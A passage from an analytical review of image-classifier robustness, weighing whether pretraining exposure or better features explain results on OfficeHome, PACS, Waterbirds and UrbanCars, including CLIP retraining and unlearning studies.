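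OfficeHome alone is weak evidence for this, because the last-layer approach's advantage on the other three styles doesn't follow their distance from ImageNet, and because fine-tuning on a small dataset can damage good features even without leakage. PACS provides stronger evidence. The two approaches tie at about 97% on its photographs, but on its sketches fine-tuning scores 77.1% and the last-layer approach only 45.9%. ImageNet features are evidently enough for photographs but not for sketches.

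The labels used in pretraining affect scores, as do the images. With MoCo-v2, a method that pretrains on images without their labels, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 scores 57.3% on OfficeHome, 8.2 points less than with labelled pretraining. If both kinds of pretraining used ImageNet's photographs, as is usual, the photographs can't explain the gap. The labels taught the network to separate kinds of object, some of which also appear in OfficeHome. That can be called leakage if the aim is to test a method, or better features if the aim is to build a good classifier.

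The paper recommends comparing methods by training them from scratch or from weights pretrained without labels. This is sensible for finding out what a method learns from the training styles, but it doesn't help much in choosing which weights and method to use together in practice, since anyone can download the better weights.

### SubpopBench's starting points

Yang and colleagues ran ERM, JTT and DFR from 11 sets of starting weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds for eight of these sets, with attributes hidden. ViT-B is a vision transformer, and SWAG is a collection of Instagram pictures with their hashtags. The networks trained on captions are the image encoders from CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and text together.

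| Network | Pretraining data | Images | ERM | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K, labels | 1.2 million | 49.4 | 52.6 | 81.2 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K, no labels (DINO) | 1.2 million | 63.9 | 64.6 | 90.0 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K, labels | 14 million | 69.9 | 73.8 | 88.9 |
| ViT-B | SWAG, hashtags | 3.6 billion | 82.7 | 81.2 | 88.6 |
| ViT-B | LAION-2B, captions | 2.3 billion | 45.2 | 46.9 | 78.4 |
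| ViT-B | OpenAI's data, captions | 400 million | 26.5 | 44.4 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, labels | 1.2 million | 67.0 | 74.3 | 89.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K, labels | 14 million | 74.5 | 75.9 | 88.3 |

Replacing ImageNet-1K with SWAG adds 33.3 points to the transformer's ERM score. Keeping ImageNet-1K and retraining the last layer with DFR adds 31.8. DFR adds only 5.9 points to the SWAG network, so the two gains mostly overlap. Across all 11 starting points, ERM scores range from 26.5% to 82.7%, while DFR scores range only from 77.4% to 90.0%. DFR's best score comes from a network pretrained on 1.2 million unlabelled images.

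Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining data improve worst-group accuracy. That holds for the transformers pretrained with labels or hashtags, but more images don't always help. LAION-2B has almost 2,000 times as many as ImageNet-1K and gives a lower ERM score. For the ResNet-50, the 7.5-point gain from ImageNet-21K becomes a two-point loss when the attributes are known.

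These scores also have no error bars, and some are clearly unstable. On CheXpert, ERM with the standard ResNet-50 scores 59.2% in this comparison and 41.7% in SubpopBench's main results. On Waterbirds, OpenAI's CLIP encoder scores 26.5% with attributes hidden and 40.4% with attributes known, and this difference can only come from model selection.

The 26.5% score understates what CLIP has learned about birds. DFR starts from an ERM network with the same pretraining and reaches 77.4%, so the features still hold much of the information needed.

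Better features can also reduce reliance on a cue, even when the training method isn't designed to do so. In Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of training images. Suppose the two classes were equally common and the pretrained features identified the bird correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the background. When the features and the background indicated different classes, the background would be right about two times in three, so a classifier that minimised training error would follow the background and get every image with a misleading background wrong. If the features were right 98% of the time, the same classifier would follow the features and get 98% of those images right.

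A real network's confidence varies from image to image, so the change should be gradual. But the calculation explains how a modest improvement in features can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. It fits the transformer results, where SWAG pretraining raises DFR's score by 7.4 points over ImageNet-1K pretraining and ERM's by more than four times as much. The SWAG data may also contain many water birds photographed on land. No experiment in the comparison removed these images, so exposure to them may have contributed to the gains.

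### CLIP on OfficeHome

With its text half attached, CLIP can classify pictures without any training on the task. Its image encoder φ and text encoder ψ give matching pictures and captions similar features. For an image *x*, the zero-shot prediction is the class *c* that maximises

cos(φ(*x*), ψ("a photo of a *c*")),

where cos measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction.

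In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared this with a range of training methods, using a CLIP model pretrained on 400 million web images. MIRO and CLIPood keep a network close to what it learned in pretraining. "Alignment" is the cosine above for an image's correct label, measured before any training on OfficeHome. Accuracies are percentages averaged over the four hidden styles.

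| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 85.4 | 88.9 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 75.0 | 78.1 | 42.9 |
| CORAL | 73.2 | 76.1 | 42.6 |
| MIRO | 85.8 | 88.8 | 56.6 |
| CLIPood | 88.3 | 90.9 | 63.9 |
| Trained on all four styles | 86.2 | 88.5 | 61.9 |

Without any OfficeHome training, CLIP beats the best published ResNet-50 score, 72.5%, by about 13 points. Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) lowers CLIP's score by more than ten points. Some of that loss may come from the settings, because Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended values and did not search for better ones. Either way, ERM is a misleading baseline here, because CLIPood beats it by 13.3 points but beats CLIP without fine-tuning by only 2.9.

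Teterwak and colleagues argue that current methods mostly exploit what the network learned in pretraining and do badly where it learned little. The split by alignment supports this on average. On OfficeHome, about one image in 11 falls into the poorly aligned part. But zero-shot classification itself relies on alignment with the correct label, so alignment is bound to predict zero-shot accuracy. It is more informative that alignment also predicts accuracy after fine-tuning, though methods that keep a network near its pretrained state will tend to keep its mistakes too.

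The OfficeHome results fit the argument less well. CLIPood improves on zero-shot accuracy by 15.8 points on the poorly aligned images and by only 2.0 on the others, so it learns something where pretraining left room for improvement. It even beats the network trained on all four styles. Many of the poorly aligned images are probably just hard. Teterwak and colleagues found that low alignment tends to go with small objects, and that pictures of beds with children's decorations are often poorly aligned.

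Low alignment doesn't show that an image's style was absent from pretraining, either. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data measures exposure more directly, but it predicted accuracy only weakly across five datasets.

The scores for each style give another reason to doubt that exposure fully explains the results. *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports zero-shot accuracies for a smaller CLIP model of 86.7% on Real-World, 85.9% on Product, 77.5% on Art and 61.4% on Clipart. The gap between the easiest and hardest styles is 25 points, about the same as for a ResNet-50 trained on the other three styles. We would expect a smaller gap if pretraining on clip art had made that style familiar. OfficeHome's clip art may simply be harder to classify, since it was also harder than product pictures in the 2017 test within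 each style.

Son and colleagues also argue that the standard benchmarks are too easy for CLIP because their domains aren't well separated. When they scored how unfamiliar each domain looked relative to the others, domains from the same benchmark clustered together. This is a reason to test on more varied data, but it doesn't prove that OfficeHome's four styles look alike. All four contain the same 65 kinds of object, so they would also cluster if the features represented objects and ignored style, as the features of a robust classifier should.

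The image score is questionable. In a related analysis, ImageNet's validation photographs scored as more unfamiliar than OfficeHome's clip art (51.6 against 28.8), even though ImageNet was the reference. Son and colleagues got a good predictor of accuracy only after averaging the image score with a score for the class names.

### Training CLIP without drawings

The clearest test of exposure is to remove a style from the pretraining data and train again. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, "renditions" (such as drawings, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous cases. They trained style classifiers on most of these images, then applied the classifiers to about 200 million captioned web images. At least 7.9% of the captioned images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

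They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million images at a time. These are the resulting zero-shot accuracies, in per cent, averaged over several ImageNet and DomainNet test sets:

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Random web images | 37.6 | 40.7 |

Removing renditions from the training data nearly halved accuracy on renditions but barely changed accuracy on photographs. Dataset size, network and training method stayed the same, so a general loss of quality can't be the cause. The relative drop was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. These results are strong evidence that exposure to renditions during training accounts for much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings.

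Renditions in the training data don't account for all of the accuracy on renditions. The model trained on photographs still recognised some renditions, and models that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The 22% may be slightly too high as a measure of generalisation, because the filter was 98% precise and could have let through about a million images that weren't photographs.

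The experiment didn't include OfficeHome, but it tested on paintings, sketches and clip art, so the result probably carries over to OfficeHome's Art and Clipart domains. It provides little evidence about the Product domain, which contains mostly photographs without backgrounds.

The group's earlier study, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), had given a different impression. It deleted the training images most similar to the test images and found that CLIP still generalised well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the reduced collection, so sketches were not new to the network even after the near-copies of test sketches were deleted. This may also be why similarity to the nearest pretraining image predicts accuracy so weakly.

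Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Son and colleagues tried to remove knowledge from an existing CLIP model instead. They trained it until its features for DomainNet images resembled its features for random noise, while using 595,000 captioned images to help it retain its other knowledge. Zero-shot accuracy then fell by 10.7 points on OfficeHome's Clipart and by 6.3 on Real-World. The larger drop on Clipart is consistent with the model losing familiarity with drawings, but DomainNet also contains photographs, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by more than five points.

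Unlearning also probably left knowledge of sketches in the model, in a form that the zero-shot classifier couldn't use. Accuracy on PACS sketches fell from 83.3% to 30.0%, but fine-tuning the altered model on ImageNet, which has very few sketches, brought it back to 71.1%. Retraining without the style is therefore much better evidence than unlearning it.

### Do the old cues still mislead vision-language models?

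Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, describe the image encoders of both CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 as vulnerable to links between objects and backgrounds. The features of a scene are close to the sum of a foreground part and a background part, and their method uses this, along with synthetic images, to learn features that ignore the background. It exceeds 90% worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds whose training set has no birds on mismatched backgrounds. Reweighting can't help there because there are no such examples to give more weight, so the improvement has to come from the features.

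Zero-shot classifiers aren't trained on a benchmark's labels, so any link they make between background and class must come from pretraining. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 such models on CelebA and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars image shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background next to another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The classifier must tell urban cars from country cars, and both the background and the object can mislead it.

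Three of the models have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (83.0% to 85.0%) but worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. The table shows rank correlations between each property of a model and its scores:

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

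Larger networks were no more robust on UrbanCars, while models with more training data tended to be. Sarridis and colleagues also compared networks that differed only in size. The larger network scored 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars on average, but it scored higher in 12 of the 26 comparisons and lower in 13. This is evidence that size doesn't reliably help, but only weak evidence that it hurts.

Careful selection of the training data may matter more. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone, but the averages mix different network designs, which may explain part of it. Models trained on filtered data also scored higher in their comparisons with the design held fixed.

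A zero-shot model might have a low worst-group score because it relies on the background, or because it matches one of the prompts poorly whatever the scene. The prompts describe urban cars as compact, sports or sedan cars and country cars as trucks, jeeps or pickups. Comparing accuracy on the same type of car across backgrounds would distinguish the two causes.

Prompts can also help reduce the effect of spurious correlations. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses phrases that name the cue, such as "a forest background", in its Waterbirds evaluation. This requires no group labels on images, but someone has to know in advance which cue to describe.

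*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests for spurious correlations in large vision-language models used without fine-tuning. It looks for correlations that usually hold but aren't reliable. If a model's accuracy drops sharply when the misleading feature is present, the paper treats this as a sign that the model depends on that feature. This test is closer than Waterbirds to how people use current models, but results from mid-2025 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

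### Telling the explanations apart on each dataset

On Colored-MNIST, pretraining is unlikely to stop ERM from relying on colour, because colour would still predict the noisy training labels better than perfect digit recognition would. A zero-shot model could avoid this failure because it isn't trained on the link between colour and label, but that wouldn't show that it can resist a spurious cue it has learned. It would also have to recognise the digits, and the CLIP model that Son and colleagues tested classifies only 22.4% of ordinary MNIST images correctly.

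Researchers could test the existing CLIP models trained with and without renditions on all four OfficeHome styles. If the two models differed on Art and Clipart but not on Real-World, the gap would measure the effect of exposure to renditions. If the model trained without renditions still outperformed a ResNet-50, that would point to better features.

MetaShift's shelf task could show whether fine-tuning makes a pretrained model rely on indoor backgrounds to identify cats. A zero-shot model hasn't been trained on the task's 400 photographs of cats on sofas and dogs on boats, so it has no reason to have learned from them that indoor animals are cats. Researchers could measure its accuracy on cats and dogs near shelves, fine-tune it on those photographs, and test it again. If its accuracy fell on dogs but rose on cats, it would have learned the indoor cue. If its accuracy fell on both, damage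 to its pretrained features would be the likelier cause.
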